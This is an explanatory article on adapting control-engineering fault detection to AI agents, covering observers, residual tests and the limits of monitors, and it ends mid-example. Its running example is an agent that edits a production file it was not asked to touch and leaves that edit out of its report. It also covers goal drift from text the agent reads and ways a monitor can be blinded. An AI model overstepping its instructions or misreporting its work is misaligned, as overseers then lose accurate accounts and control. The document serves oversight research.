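# Detecting gaps between commanded and executed actions in AI agents

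## The problem and the comparison with machines

AI agents are language models connected to software tools, so the text they produce can edit files, run programs or send messages. An agent can do more or less than its user asked, or something else. Control engineers have worked on the same problem in valves, motors and autopilots for decades, and call it fault detection. Their methods compare the command a machine received with measurements of what it did. The question is how much of this applies to agents.

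A valve on a hot-water pipe might receive a signal to open to 50% but open only to 40% because its stem is worn. A flow meter downstream can reveal the problem without anyone inspecting the valve. If a 50% opening should let through 10 litres a minute and the meter reads 8, there is a fault somewhere between the signal and the water.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to raise the timeout in one configuration file, the test server's. The agent does so, but it also makes the same change in the production server's file, and its final message mentions only the first edit. This case has no equivalent of the flow meter. A version history may show both edits to someone who checks it, but it doesn't mark the second one as unwanted.

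### The feedback loop

Suppose the valve feeds a tank that should stay at 60 °C. This target is called the setpoint. A thermometer (the sensor) measures the temperature, and a controller subtracts the reading from 60 and works out how far to open the valve (the actuator). The valve lets in hot water, which warms the tank and its contents (together called the plant). Then the thermometer takes another reading and the cycle repeats.

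Feedback keeps the temperature right by compensating for faults, which also hides them. If the worn valve opens only four fifths as far as the controller commands, the tank cools a little, and the controller raises its signal until it is sending 62.5% to get the 50% it needs. The tank stays at 60 °C. Someone who watches only the temperature will miss the fault, but comparing the signal with the flow will reveal it.

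Engineers automate that comparison with an observer, a computer model of the valve and tank that runs alongside them. It receives the same control signals and predicts the next sensor readings. The residual is the reading minus the prediction. When the plant is working properly, the residual fluctuates around zero because of noise. With the worn valve, the observer predicts 12.5 litres a minute, the meter reads 10, and the residual stays around minus 2.5. The mathematical work is in building a good predictor and deciding how large a residual should raise an alarm.

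### How an agent runs

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical agent as a language model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that passes text between the two. The control loop sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools, and the model returns text. If the text contains a tool call, such as a request to write specific lines to a file, the framework executes it. The control loop then adds the result to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, which the user reads as the agent's report. Engineers call the software around the model the harness.

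The closing message comes out of the same model, by the same process, as the tool calls did.

### Four records that can disagree

After a run, there are four things to look at. The command is what the user instructed, including any limits stated or clearly implied. The executed action is what happened to the files and services. The action log is the list of tool calls or system events recorded by software other than the model. The self-report is the agent's own account. In the two-file example, the command and the self-report cover one file, but the executed action affects two, and a good log lists both.

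People easily confuse the log with the executed action. The standard cautionary example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve received the signal to close but stayed open. Control Global's *What Caused the Three Mile Island Accident?* explains that the valve's status light followed the signal and the valve itself had no position switch, so the operators did not know it was stuck. It proposes adding such a switch and an alarm that sounds whenever signal and position conflict. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and says that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy". The US regulator later called for position indication in the control room for these valves, as recorded in the NRC's *Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing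 Requirements*.

Like that light, a log line saying that an agent's script ran without errors shows only that the call went out. Zheng and colleagues note that a single shell command can escape monitoring inside the agent framework, because the log contains one line even if the script wrote to twenty files. Their monitor therefore runs outside the framework and links the text passing to and from the model with events in the operating system's kernel, so that what the model requested can be compared with what the computer did.

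Fault detection in a plant compares the command with the executed action, using sensor readings as a proxy for the action. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest equivalent for agents. It defines the set of actions that a prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly, takes snapshots of the file system before and after the run, and records shell commands and the agent's internal tool calls through separate channels. An action counts as overeager if it is outside the authorised set and either changes something or reads from a location listed beforehand as sensitive.

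Detecting a gap between commanded and executed actions requires a record of the command as well as a log of the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched*, a 2026 study of 63 public artifacts on agents, found monitoring or traces clearly present in 37 of them, but it notes that knowing an agent called an API does not show who authorised the call.

Audits of reporting leave the command aside and compare the self-report with the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, line up the agent's stated plan, its executed log and its final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the harness records the log as the calls happen, which is why the log can serve as a check on the other two. (The plan is a poor stand-in for the command, since an agent may announce beforehand that it will do something nobody asked for.)

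Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much a reader misses by seeing only an agent's reports. They put the same questions about the state of the work to a model that had read only the reports and to one that had the full record of the run. Over 37 coding tasks, the model with only the reports answered 52.0% correctly, and the one with the full record answered 92.7%. In one run, the agent had discovered that changing a password and then connecting from another device could trigger a server error with certain custom user accounts, but its progress reports did not convey this. Some of the gap is expected, because summaries are meant to leave out detail. But a gap of about 36 points remained on the questions that two language models had both labelled relevant to a supervisor's decisions. The agents themselves answered 93.6% of the questions correctly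 when asked, so they could supply much of the information missing from their routine reports.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich write that developers often read the closing message, perhaps glance at the changes, and move on. In effect, they compare the command with the self-report. Those two records agree in the two-file example.

### Mapping the loop onto an agent

| Part of the loop | Heated tank | Agent deployment | Where the match is loose |
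|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | 60 °C | The user's instruction | A sentence leaves most of its limits unstated |
| Controller | Temperature controller | The language model | The model usually writes the report too |
| Actuator | Hot-water valve | Tool layer: file editor, shell, network calls | One call can start a long script |
| Plant | Tank and water | Files, databases, online services | No equations of motion |
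| Sensor | Thermometer, flow meter | Action logs | Side effects may leave no entry |

An instruction to an AI agent is open to interpretation in a way that a machine setting of sixty degrees is not. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, Schneier and Raghavan imagine an agent that is supposed to save money on a phone plan and cancels the plan. They call the gap between an instruction's wording and its intended meaning the "Genie coefficient". Someone therefore has to judge what counts as a deviation before monitoring can start. An agent that changes a second configuration file may have overstepped, or the two servers may need matching timeouts, in which case a competent colleague would have changed both files.

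Some unneeded changes do not warrant an alarm. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, took finished patches from 18 models, undid one block of changes at a time and reran the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were not needed to pass the tests. The figure for human developers' patches was about 14%, though agents had the higher share under a stricter check of behaviour. A monitor that treated every unneeded edit as a fault would also flag a good deal of human work.

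An agent's model both chooses the actions and writes the account of them that most people read afterwards, so an error in the model can corrupt both. This differs from the tank, where a thermometer produces the reading and the temperature controller has no part in writing it.

The complaint about missing equations covers two different predictions. The effect of a particular tool call is usually easy to predict, often more exactly than the flow through a valve: a request to write 30 on line 12 of a file should leave 30 on that line and every other file unchanged. It is much harder to predict which tool calls will follow from an instruction, since many different sequences would do the job properly and the same model may produce another one tomorrow. The comparison with machines therefore holds for the actuator, which corresponds to the tool call, but is weaker for the controller, which corresponds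 to the model. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) replaces the missing equations with a predictor learned from healthy runs, so its residual measures deviation from usual behaviour rather than from the command.

Some researchers give the model a role other than controller. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat the harness as the controller and the model as a random policy that it governs because, they argue, the model retains nothing between steps except what the harness feeds back to it. They cite Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in one harness and 55.4% in another. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) place the model a level above the controller. They consider language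 models too random to control a plant directly, so conventional controllers run it, and the model proposes new operating modes or setpoints that an external validator must accept before they take effect. Where to put the monitor depends on the arrangement, because the unwanted edit would be a disturbance that the harness failed to correct in Zhang's and a bad proposal that the validator should have stopped in Vyas's.

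### Actuator faults and setpoint deviations

If the tank's valve is sound but somebody has changed the setpoint from 60 to 70 °C, the controller commands a wider opening, the valve opens exactly that far, and the tank settles at 70 °C. An observer that receives the real control signals predicts this behaviour, so its residual stays near zero. The monitor that detected the worn valve correctly raises no alarm, because no device has failed. To detect the change, someone has to compare the setpoint in use with a copy of the operators' authorised value that the intruder could not also alter.

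The worn valve is an actuator fault, in which a device's output doesn't match the signal it received. The altered target is a setpoint deviation, in which the controller and actuator work correctly but towards the wrong goal.

An agent can fail in either way. Suppose a user asks for a change to the test server's file only. The model might request the correct edit, but a bug in the editing tool writes the new value to every file of that name. Comparing the tool calls with the file system will reveal this error. Or the model might conclude that the two servers ought to match and call the tool once for each. Both calls work correctly, so checking them against their effects will reveal nothing wrong. Detecting this error requires comparing the log with the user's instruction.

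Why the goal shifted makes no difference here. The model may have misread a sentence, guessed too generously at what the user wanted, or deliberately pursued something else, but in each case the tools carried out its requests correctly. For monitoring purposes, a slip such as writing the wrong file name belongs in the same category, because the tool applied the request it received even though the model's aim may have been right.

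A tank's setpoint changes when a person or another program changes it, but an agent can also revise its own. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) models the goal as a variable, ζ(t) = Γ(I(t − τ)), where I is the information the agent holds (observations, memory, tool outputs, messages from people), Γ turns that information into a goal, and τ is a delay. The paper's scale of agency has five levels, from a fixed control law to systems that revise their own objectives while running. In this model, a setpoint deviation can occur without an intruder. For example, a coding agent's goal can change when it reads an old note about keeping the servers in sync, which the user may never have seen. Logs don't record ζ, so a monitor has only the tool calls that follow from it.

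### Proposals and doubts

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier thinks too much alignment research consists of observations about particular models and does not generalise. The paper describes ten layers, from hardware to society, at which one could measure and intervene. It also works through a toy case in which a safety score is a noisy linear function of the model's weights, yₜ = cᵀwₜ + vₜ, and a standard optimal controller holds the score near a target.

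Beren (2025), in *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem*, applies feedback control to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Beren argues that without feedback, everything depends on loading exactly the right values at the start, as in a space programme that makes no course corrections. Two other papers are closer to working software. *The CASE Framework* (2026) surveys designs that give each agent an explicit controlled variable and setpoint, and *When control meets large language models* (2026) reviews how control theory and language models can each be applied to the other, including the use of language models to design and diagnose controllers.

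These are mostly proposals for steering. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* more modestly proposes automated monitoring that flags anomalies during a run and then halts the agent or calls a human. It argues that experience in safety-critical industries offers a foundation for this monitoring.

The sceptics' main objection is that nobody has the model that control theory needs. Perrier reports it fairly, noting that AI systems have billions of parameters, strongly nonlinear behaviour and properties that resist formal description. The reply is that stochastic and robust control are designed for uncertain systems, and that even rough models can give useful bounds. This is less persuasive because the toy case assumes that the vector c is known, and nobody has such a vector for "did what the user meant". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Beren's essay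 makes the same complaint about self-improvement, saying that we do not know its "relevant physics", that learning it is the hard part, and that control theory is "a framework at best".

The lack of an accurate model may be a bigger problem for detection than for steering. A thermostat can keep a room warm without a model of the room because feedback corrects for the designer's errors. With an observer, mistakes in the model enter the residual, the difference between predicted and measured behavior, where they can look just like faults. Detection in agents therefore depends heavily on how much honest runs of the same instruction differ, and on whether an unrequested edit to a second file stands out from that variation.

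## How residuals reveal actuator faults and altered setpoints

An observer predicts a plant's next readings from a set of equations, and the same equations show what a fault does to the residual. Fattore and Valcher (2024), in *A data-driven approach to UIO-based fault diagnosis*, write them in a standard form, with time running in steps numbered k:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + Bf(k) + Ed(k)

y(k) = Cx(k)

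Here x is the state, the numbers that describe the plant's condition (such as a temperature or a water level), and y is the sensor readings. The control signal u is what the controller sent. The fault f is whatever the actuator added to that signal or left out, so the plant receives u + f. The disturbance d covers influences that nobody commands or measures, such as a cold draught. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the actuators affect it, E how the disturbances affect it, and C how the state variables combine in the sensor readings. B multiplies both u and f because a faulty valve still acts on the plant through the same pipe.

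### The observer's error

The observer runs the same equation without f and d, whose values nobody can supply, and adds a correction:

x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k) + L(y(k) − Cx̂(k))

The symbol x̂ stands for the estimated state. The bracket is the residual r(k), and the gain L sets how strongly each residual pulls the estimate towards the readings. Let e = x − x̂ be the estimation error. Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's gives

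e(k+1) = (A − LC)e(k) + Bf(k) + Ed(k)

r(k) = Ce(k)

The control signal has dropped out, because plant and observer received the same u.

With no fault or disturbance, each step multiplies the error by A − LC. The designer picks L so that all of this matrix's eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, which makes any initial error fade and the residual go to zero, no matter what the controller commands. A fault adds Bf to the error at every step, so the error cannot fade. If the fault is constant, the error settles at (I − A + LC)⁻¹Bf, where I is the identity matrix, and the residual settles at C times that. Some faults have no effect on the sensors, so no choice of L will reveal them.

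### A tank with a weak pump

For example, a tank might lose a tenth of its water through a drain every minute while a pump adds u litres. A sensor measures the water in the tank, so the model is x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k) + f(k) and y = x. Pumping 1.0 litre a minute holds the tank at 10 litres. With an observer gain of 0.4, A − LC is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the error follows e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) + f(k).

Now the pump starts to deliver 0.2 litres a minute less than its command, so f = −0.2. After one minute the tank holds 9.8 litres, but the observer predicted 10, so the residual is −0.2. A minute later the reading is 9.62 and the prediction is 9.92, so the residual is −0.3. The residual is −0.35 after the third minute and eventually settles at −0.4, where it stays the same from one minute to the next: 0.5 × (−0.4) − 0.2 = −0.4.

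The size of the residual depends on the gain L as well as the fault. With L = 0, the observer would not use the readings and the residual would grow to −2, but an error in the starting guess would shrink by only a tenth each minute. With L = 0.9, that error disappears in one step, but the same fault leaves a residual of only −0.2 because the observer's estimate closely follows the readings, which include the fault's effect.

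One can calculate the fault from the residuals. In the tank, f(k) = r(k+1) − 0.5r(k), so residuals of −0.2 and −0.3 give −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, which is the missing water. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) applies the same reasoning to robots. It estimates the commands a robot executed from the distance and direction it moved, and treats a mismatch with the planned commands as evidence of an attack on the actuators. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) uses the estimated fault to correct a drone's control signal, so that the drone gets roughly the input it would have received without the fault.

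### What feedback hides

With the pump command fixed at 1.0, the weak pump would let the tank fall to 8 litres, and anyone reading the gauge would notice. A controller with integral action prevents this by keeping a running total of past shortfalls and adjusting the pump until the shortfall is gone. Let u = 0.5(10 − y) + w, where the total w starts at 1.0 and grows by 0.1(10 − y) each minute. The pump weakens at minute 0:

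| Minute | Water (litres) | Pump command | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.80 | 1.10 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 9.72 | 1.16 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 9.71 | 1.19 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 9.77 | 1.22 | −0.39 |
| 10 | 9.94 | 1.21 | −0.40 |
| Long run | 10.00 | 1.20 | −0.40 |

The drain still takes 1.0 litre a minute, so the command has to rise to 1.2 for the weakened pump to replace that water. The volume of water falls by less than a third of a litre, then recovers. The residual takes the same values as it did without feedback, because u cancelled out of the error equation.

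*Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that feedback makes faults harder to detect. In the tank, feedback obscures a fault in the water level but not in the residual. The residual is unaffected only because the observer's model is exact. If the model's value for the pump's strength were slightly wrong, every change in the command would produce a small residual even without a fault.

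Some control systems are designed to hide faults. Khaki, Kiliç and Yilmaz (2018), in *Active Fault Tolerant Control of Grid-Connected DER*, simulated a converter that connects a local power source to the grid. Both of its residuals stayed at zero until an actuator failed at 0.8 seconds. They then jumped, which triggered a "virtual actuator", a block of software between the controller and the failed hardware that reshaped the commands so the controller could continue unchanged. The residuals returned to zero as the power output approached its target again, so someone who looked only at the end of the record would conclude that the converter was healthy.

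### How actuators fail

Actuators rarely fail by a constant amount. *Asymptotic Tracking Control of Uncertain MIMO Nonlinear Systems* (2022) uses a common formula for the applied input, ρu + ε, where ρ is the actuator's effectiveness (1 when healthy) and ε is an offset. In the notation above, f = (ρ − 1)u + ε. The table applies this formula to the tank under integral control and adds saturation as a cap on the input.

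| Fault | Applied input | f | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of effectiveness, 80% left | 0.8u | −0.2u | Settles at −0.5 |
| Stuck at 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 − u | Zero until the command changes |
| Drifting down by 0.01 a minute | u − 0.01k | −0.01k | Falls by about 0.02 a minute |
| Saturated at 1.1 | u, but at most 1.1 | 1.1 − u if u is above 1.1, otherwise 0 | Zero until the command passes 1.1 |

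A pump with 80% effectiveness gives a larger residual than the constant fault did because the controller keeps raising the command, eventually to 1.25, and the shortfall grows with it. A pump stuck at 1.0 litre a minute is harder to detect because that happens to be the flow the tank needs, so no residual appears until someone requests a different level. *Quantifying Maximum Actuator Degradation for a Given H₂/H∞ Performance* (2024) classes stuck actuators, and floating ones that exert no controlled force, as total faults. It classes weaker or noisier responses as partial faults.

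Faults can also combine. If the 80% pump also accepts no command above 1.2, it delivers at most 0.96 litres a minute and the tank settles at 9.6, so the controller can no longer mask the fault. *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of InverterBased Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes a conventional scheme that reduces the control signals to a degraded actuator to keep it away from its limits.

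When an actuator drifts, it helps to estimate the fault's size as well as raise an alarm. In *Ultra Local Nonlinear Unknown Input Observers for Robust Fault Reconstruction*, Ghanipoor, Murguia and colleagues (2022) separate detection (is a fault occurring?), isolation (where is it?) and estimation (how large is it?). They assume the fault follows a simple curve over a short interval, and add the fault and its rates of change to the states the observer estimates. If the fault grows slowly compared with the plant's dynamics, an operator can use the estimate to predict when the fault will matter and schedule the repair.

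### Disturbances and unknown-input observers

The analysis so far ignored the disturbance d, which enters the error equation in the same way as the fault. If evaporation removes 0.2 litres a minute from the tank, the residual settles at −0.4 and we wrongly infer a pump fault.

Suppose instead that two identical tanks stand outdoors, each with its own pump and sensor, and rain adds the same unknown amount to both. The difference between the two readings doesn't depend on the rain, but it changes if one pump weakens. An observer for the difference will therefore respond to a weakened pump but not to rain.

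An unknown-input observer does this for any linear plant that has suitable sensors. In Fattore and Valcher's version the estimate is x̂ = z + Dy, where z is the observer's internal state and the designer chooses D so that (I − DC)E = 0. With the other matrices chosen to match, the error becomes

e(k+1) = Fe(k) + (I − DC)Bf(k)

and d has vanished from it, however large the disturbance may be. They choose F so that a wrong starting guess disappears completely after a few steps instead of fading.

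Recovering an arbitrary fault requires more sensors. Fattore and Valcher prove that, with m actuators and r independent disturbances, it requires rank([CB CE]) = m + r. Each actuator and each disturbance must change the readings in a way that no combination of the others can reproduce, which takes at least m + r sensors. The single tank doesn't meet this condition because it has one sensor for two unknowns, the pump fault and the evaporation. The two tanks in the rain meet it if only one pump is suspect, but not if both are, because a weak left pump and an overactive right pump change the difference between the readings in the same way.

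Their simulation had one actuator, two disturbances and three sensors, the minimum. Although the disturbances reached 5 in size and the fault was only around 1, the observer reconstructed the fault exactly once its starting error had vanished, which happened within three steps. Beginning the estimation earlier could cause false alarms because some of that error remained. The simulated sensors had no noise, unlike those in a real plant.

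### Which actuator is it?

With a third tank in the same rain, we can identify the faulty pump by monitoring the differences between tanks 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3. If pump 1 weakens, both differences involving tank 1 change, while the difference between tanks 2 and 3 stays at zero. A fault in each pump produces a different pattern. Engineers call such a set of observers a bank, in which each observer is built to ignore certain faults and respond to the rest.

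Fattore and Valcher's condition requires more than three sensors for three pumps and a disturbance. The bank works with three because it assumes that only one pump fails at a time. Fattore and Valcher name both the bank and this assumption as ways to relax their requirements. If all three pumps weakened equally, the readings would look like those from a drier day.

*Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* reports an experiment on a propeller-driven rig with three residuals, one for each fault. One fault was a small mass stuck to a propeller, which changed the pitch angle but not the elevation. The residual designed for that fault detected it.

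Isolation gets harder when several actuators can do the same job. Cristofaro and Johansen (2013), in *Fault-Tolerant Control Allocation*, study a ship with more thrusters than directions of motion. They give thruster j an effectiveness δⱼ, so its fault enters the error as (δⱼ − 1)uⱼWⱼ, where uⱼ is the thruster's command and Wⱼ is the direction in which it pushes the state. A fault in an idle thruster doesn't affect the residual, because uⱼ = 0. Each observer in their bank assigns a separate residual axis to each thruster in a chosen group of k₀, where k₀ is the largest size for which every group of that size pushes in independent directions. A fault in a thruster outside the group produces a mixture of these axes, which a single observer cannot distinguish from two simultaneous faults.

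Cristofaro and Johansen therefore run one observer for every group of k₀ thrusters, and show that this isolates up to k₀ − 1 simultaneous faults. By their formula, a ship with five thrusters and k₀ = 3 needs ten observers and can isolate up to two simultaneous faults. Redundancy also gives the controller options that aren't available with the tanks. It can make selected thrusters act together for a while, without changing the ship's motion, to find out which group is losing effectiveness. It can then shift the work to the healthy thrusters.

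### Designing the observer from recordings

Someone has to supply the matrices. For the tank these are just 0.9 and 1, but for a large plant the modelling can be most of the work. Fattore and Valcher's main result removes this step. Instead, an engineer records the plant's commands, states and readings over a period with no actuator faults. The engineer doesn't have to measure any disturbances that occur during that period.

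The recordings go into tables with one column per time step, and two rank tests on the tables reveal whether a suitable observer exists. If it does, the algorithm looks for four matrices T₁ to T₄ that express every next state in the record as

x(k+1) = T₁u(k) + T₂y(k) + T₃x(k) + T₄y(k+1)

with T₃ chosen so that errors die out in a few steps and T₁ so that every fault remains visible in the residual. The observer's own matrices follow directly from these four. In their example, 150 time steps were enough. Curiously, the recordings can suffice to build the observer without sufficing to recover the plant's equations, because the observer never needs to know how the disturbances act in full.

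The method requires commands and disturbances that vary enough to exercise the whole plant. The engineer must be able to measure the full state while recording, even if fewer sensors are available afterwards. Someone must also know that the recorded period was free of faults, because the method would otherwise treat the behavior of an already weak pump as normal.

### Setting the alarm

Real readings contain noise, so a healthy residual is never exactly zero. If the noise is Gaussian with known statistics, a Kalman filter (an observer whose gain suits the noise) produces residuals that scatter around zero with a known covariance Σ. Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, use the usual statistic

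J(k) = r(k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r(k)

which measures how improbable the residual is under normal operation. For a single sensor it is just (r/σ)², with σ the standard deviation. In a healthy plant J follows a chi-squared distribution, and the engineer reads the threshold off a table for whatever false-alarm rate is tolerable. With one sensor and a rate of 1% per step, the threshold is 6.63.

Suppose the tank's residual has a standard deviation of 0.2 when there is no fault. The weak pump's residual of −0.4 is two standard deviations from zero, so the 1% test has a 28% chance of raising an alarm each minute and usually takes a few minutes to detect the fault. A fault a quarter as large shifts the residual by only −0.1, which raises the chance of an alarm each minute from 1% with no fault to 2%, a change an operator would hardly notice.

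The cumulative sum test, CUSUM, is better at small persistent shifts because it remembers them. A version for shortfalls is

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) − r(k)/σ − 0.25)

with an alarm when S passes a threshold h. In a healthy plant the 0.25 keeps pulling the sum back to zero. A mean residual of −0.1 adds 0.5 per step against it, so S climbs by 0.25 a minute on average. The table gives approximate averages in minutes for the tank, counting from when the residual has reached its settled level:

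| Test | Between false alarms | To detect −0.4 | To detect −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, 1% per step | 100 | 4 | 50 |
| Chi-squared, 0.135% per step | 740 | 9 | 280 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 140 | 3 | 17 |
| CUSUM, h = 8 | 740 | 5 | 29 |

Raising either threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. At equal false-alarm rates, CUSUM finds the small fault about ten times sooner. It has an advantage in this comparison because it looks only for shortfalls, and adding a second sum for excesses would roughly double its false alarms. Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues deployed CUSUM alongside a "bad-data" detector on a water treatment system. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) designs a detector to meet a false-alarm rate that the user specifies.

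Those rates hold only if the model is right. Ghanipoor and colleagues warn that linear models of nonlinear plants often produce many false alarms and missed faults, because the monitor cannot distinguish a fault from a mismatch between the model and the plant. When the noise distribution is unknown, Fattore and Valcher suggest setting the threshold at the largest residual that noise could produce. This avoids false alarms from noise, but a fault can go unnoticed as long as its residual stays below the threshold.

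### An altered setpoint

In the next example, the tank has a healthy pump and a simpler controller, u = 0.5(s − y), where s is the setpoint. The operators want s = 10. Without integral action, the tank settles below its setpoint, at 8.33 litres, which doesn't matter here. Then somebody changes s to 10.5. The controller sends a stronger signal, the pump carries it out correctly, and the water rises to 8.75 litres.

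As with the tank reset to 70 °C, the observer's residual stays at zero because u cancels from the error equation and f is zero. Better sensors or a lower threshold would make no difference.

What does reveal the change is a second comparison, between the control signal and the signal that the commanded setpoint would have produced from the same reading:

q = u − 0.5(10 − y) = 0.5(10.5 − y) − 0.5(10 − y) = 0.25

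This is the controller-side residual. The reading y cancels, so q jumps to 0.25 at once and stays there whatever happens to the water. The results are reversed for the weak pump. The observer's residual goes to −0.4, while q stays at zero because the controller still computes the right signal from the reading.

In *Application of the unified control and detection framework*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2021) explain why both residuals are necessary by counting data streams and checks. A plant with p control signals and m sensors produces p + m streams of data. The observer's residual has m components, so it leaves p directions in the data unchecked, and someone who knows the plant can hide an attack there. The controller supplies the missing p checks, because the readings and the setpoint determine what each control signal should be. The residual they use for this is free of the plant's noise,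 for the same reason that y cancelled above, so its threshold can be very tight. They caution that the schemes suit laboratory conditions and would need modification for industry.

Xue and colleagues apply the idea by running a model of the controller at the plant. The model predicts the control signal from the readings and the setpoint, then compares the prediction with the signal that arrives. They prove that the pattern of the two residuals distinguishes faults in the plant from tampering with the signals. The extra computation can be small because a single state observer can supply both residuals, as Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*.

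### The monitor's copy of the instruction

The calculation of q used 10, the operators' setpoint. If the monitor had read the setpoint from the controller's memory instead, it would have found 10.5, computed 0.5(10.5 − y), and obtained a residual of zero. The monitor therefore has to get the operators' value from somewhere other than the controller's memory.

An attacker can change setpoints as they travel over a network from a control centre to a distant controller. In *Setpoint Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lucia, Gheitasi and Ghaderi (2021) design a detector for this case, prove that one exists for linear systems with operating limits, and simulate it on the flight control of a single-engine fighter. According to *Intrusion Detection and Localization for Networked Embedded Control Systems* (2021), earlier detectors relied on the controller being secure and ran on the same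 computer, so an attack on the controller's software could also disable the detector. *Sound and Complete Runtime Security Monitor for Application Software* (2016) gives the monitor its own models of the controller, the sensor and the plant. For a water tank, these models allow the monitor to check the controller's output even if an attacker has changed one of the controller's internal parameters.

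A monitor for an AI agent faces the same problem. Once the old note about keeping the servers in sync has changed the coding agent's goal, a monitor that compares the tool calls with the agent's current plan will find no mismatch, because the plan now includes both servers. A monitor that relies on the agent's own summary of the task will also miss the change. The monitor therefore needs a copy of the user's original words, stored before the run begins in a place where the agent can't write. It should update that copy if the user adds halfway through that the production server needs the new timeout too, but not because of a sentence in a file the agent opens.

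The tank's monitor had the formula 0.5(s − y) as well as a copy of the instruction, so it could work out what a faithful controller would have sent. The closest equivalent for an agent would be a second copy of the model, given the original instruction and the same tool results. Its tool calls would differ from the agent's for harmless reasons, so this residual would be noisy, whereas the tank's was exact. A worse problem arises if the agent misread the original instruction, because a copy of the same model may well misread it the same way, and then the residual is zero. The second copy can show that something replaced or added to the instruction along the way, but detecting a misreading takes a separate judgement of what the instruction permits, such as the list of authorised actions that Qu and colleagues draw up for each task.

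## What no monitor can detect or attribute

Some deviations are undetectable even to a monitor that knows the plant's equations exactly and remembers every reading. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) shows which ones for plants that obey linear equations. The paper is about attacks, but an ordinary failure enters its equations in the same way, as an unknown input.

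### Static, dynamic and active monitors

A static monitor checks the readings from each moment separately, for example by testing whether two gauges on the same pipe agree. A dynamic monitor also uses a model of how the plant behaves over time to compare readings from different moments, as a state observer does. An active monitor is a dynamic monitor that also sends test signals into the plant.

A monitor detects a deviation if it reports that something is wrong, and identifies it if it names exactly the components responsible. Pasqualetti and colleagues call a deviation undetectable by a class of monitors if no monitor in the class detects it, and unidentifiable if none identifies it. An undetectable deviation is always unidentifiable, but a monitor can often detect a deviation that it can't identify.

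Let y(a, f) be the full series of readings from a plant that starts in state a and undergoes deviation f. Then f is undetectable by a dynamic monitor if there is a starting state b for which

y(a, f) = y(b, 0)

at all times. A healthy plant that started from b would have given the same readings, so any monitor that raised an alarm here would also raise a false alarm on the healthy plant.

A static monitor checks only the current readings. If a tank holds 9.8 litres when the earlier readings and commands imply 10, the monitor cannot detect the difference, because 9.8 is a normal reading by itself. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that a static monitor misses every deviation that acts only on the plant's internal state. An attacker can also evade one by falsifying readings, and on a standard 14-node model of a power grid, as few as four falsified measurements are enough. A dynamic monitor,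 which also uses earlier readings and commands, detects the attack however many measurements the attacker falsifies, provided it has one trustworthy reading of a generator's rotor angle.

The order of events also matters in text. Akrout and Wilson (2026), in *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector and fit two linear models to the sequences, one for correct answers and one for answers with invented facts. They prove that two such models can produce almost the same mix of vectors while differing greatly in how one vector leads to the next. A classifier that ignores order then does little better than guessing, but the error rate of one that compares the two models' prediction residuals falls exponentially with the length of the answer. The guarantees apply to the fitted models, with Gaussian noise,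 and the task was to detect invented facts rather than disobeyed instructions.

### Zero dynamics

For dynamic monitors, Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that a deviation is undetectable exactly when it excites only the plant's zero dynamics, meaning internal motion that leaves all the readings unchanged. The proof relies on linearity, which means that the effects of the starting state and of the deviation simply add up. Subtracting y(b, 0) from both sides of the equation above gives

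y(a − b, f) = 0

so an undetectable deviation is one that, from some starting state, holds every reading at zero. The argument also works in reverse: if we add such a motion to any healthy run, the readings do not change.

To find these motions, we look for a number ν, a nonzero state x and a direction g that satisfy

(νI − A)x = Bg and Cx = 0

The first equation implies that the deviation f(k) = gνᵏ multiplies the state by ν at every step, and the second implies that the sensors do not respond to that state. Engineers call ν a zero of the plant.

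Here is a small example with two state variables and one sensor:

x₁(k+1) = 0.5x₁(k) + x₂(k) + f(k)

x₂(k+1) = 0.2x₂(k) − 0.9f(k)

y(k) = x₁(k)

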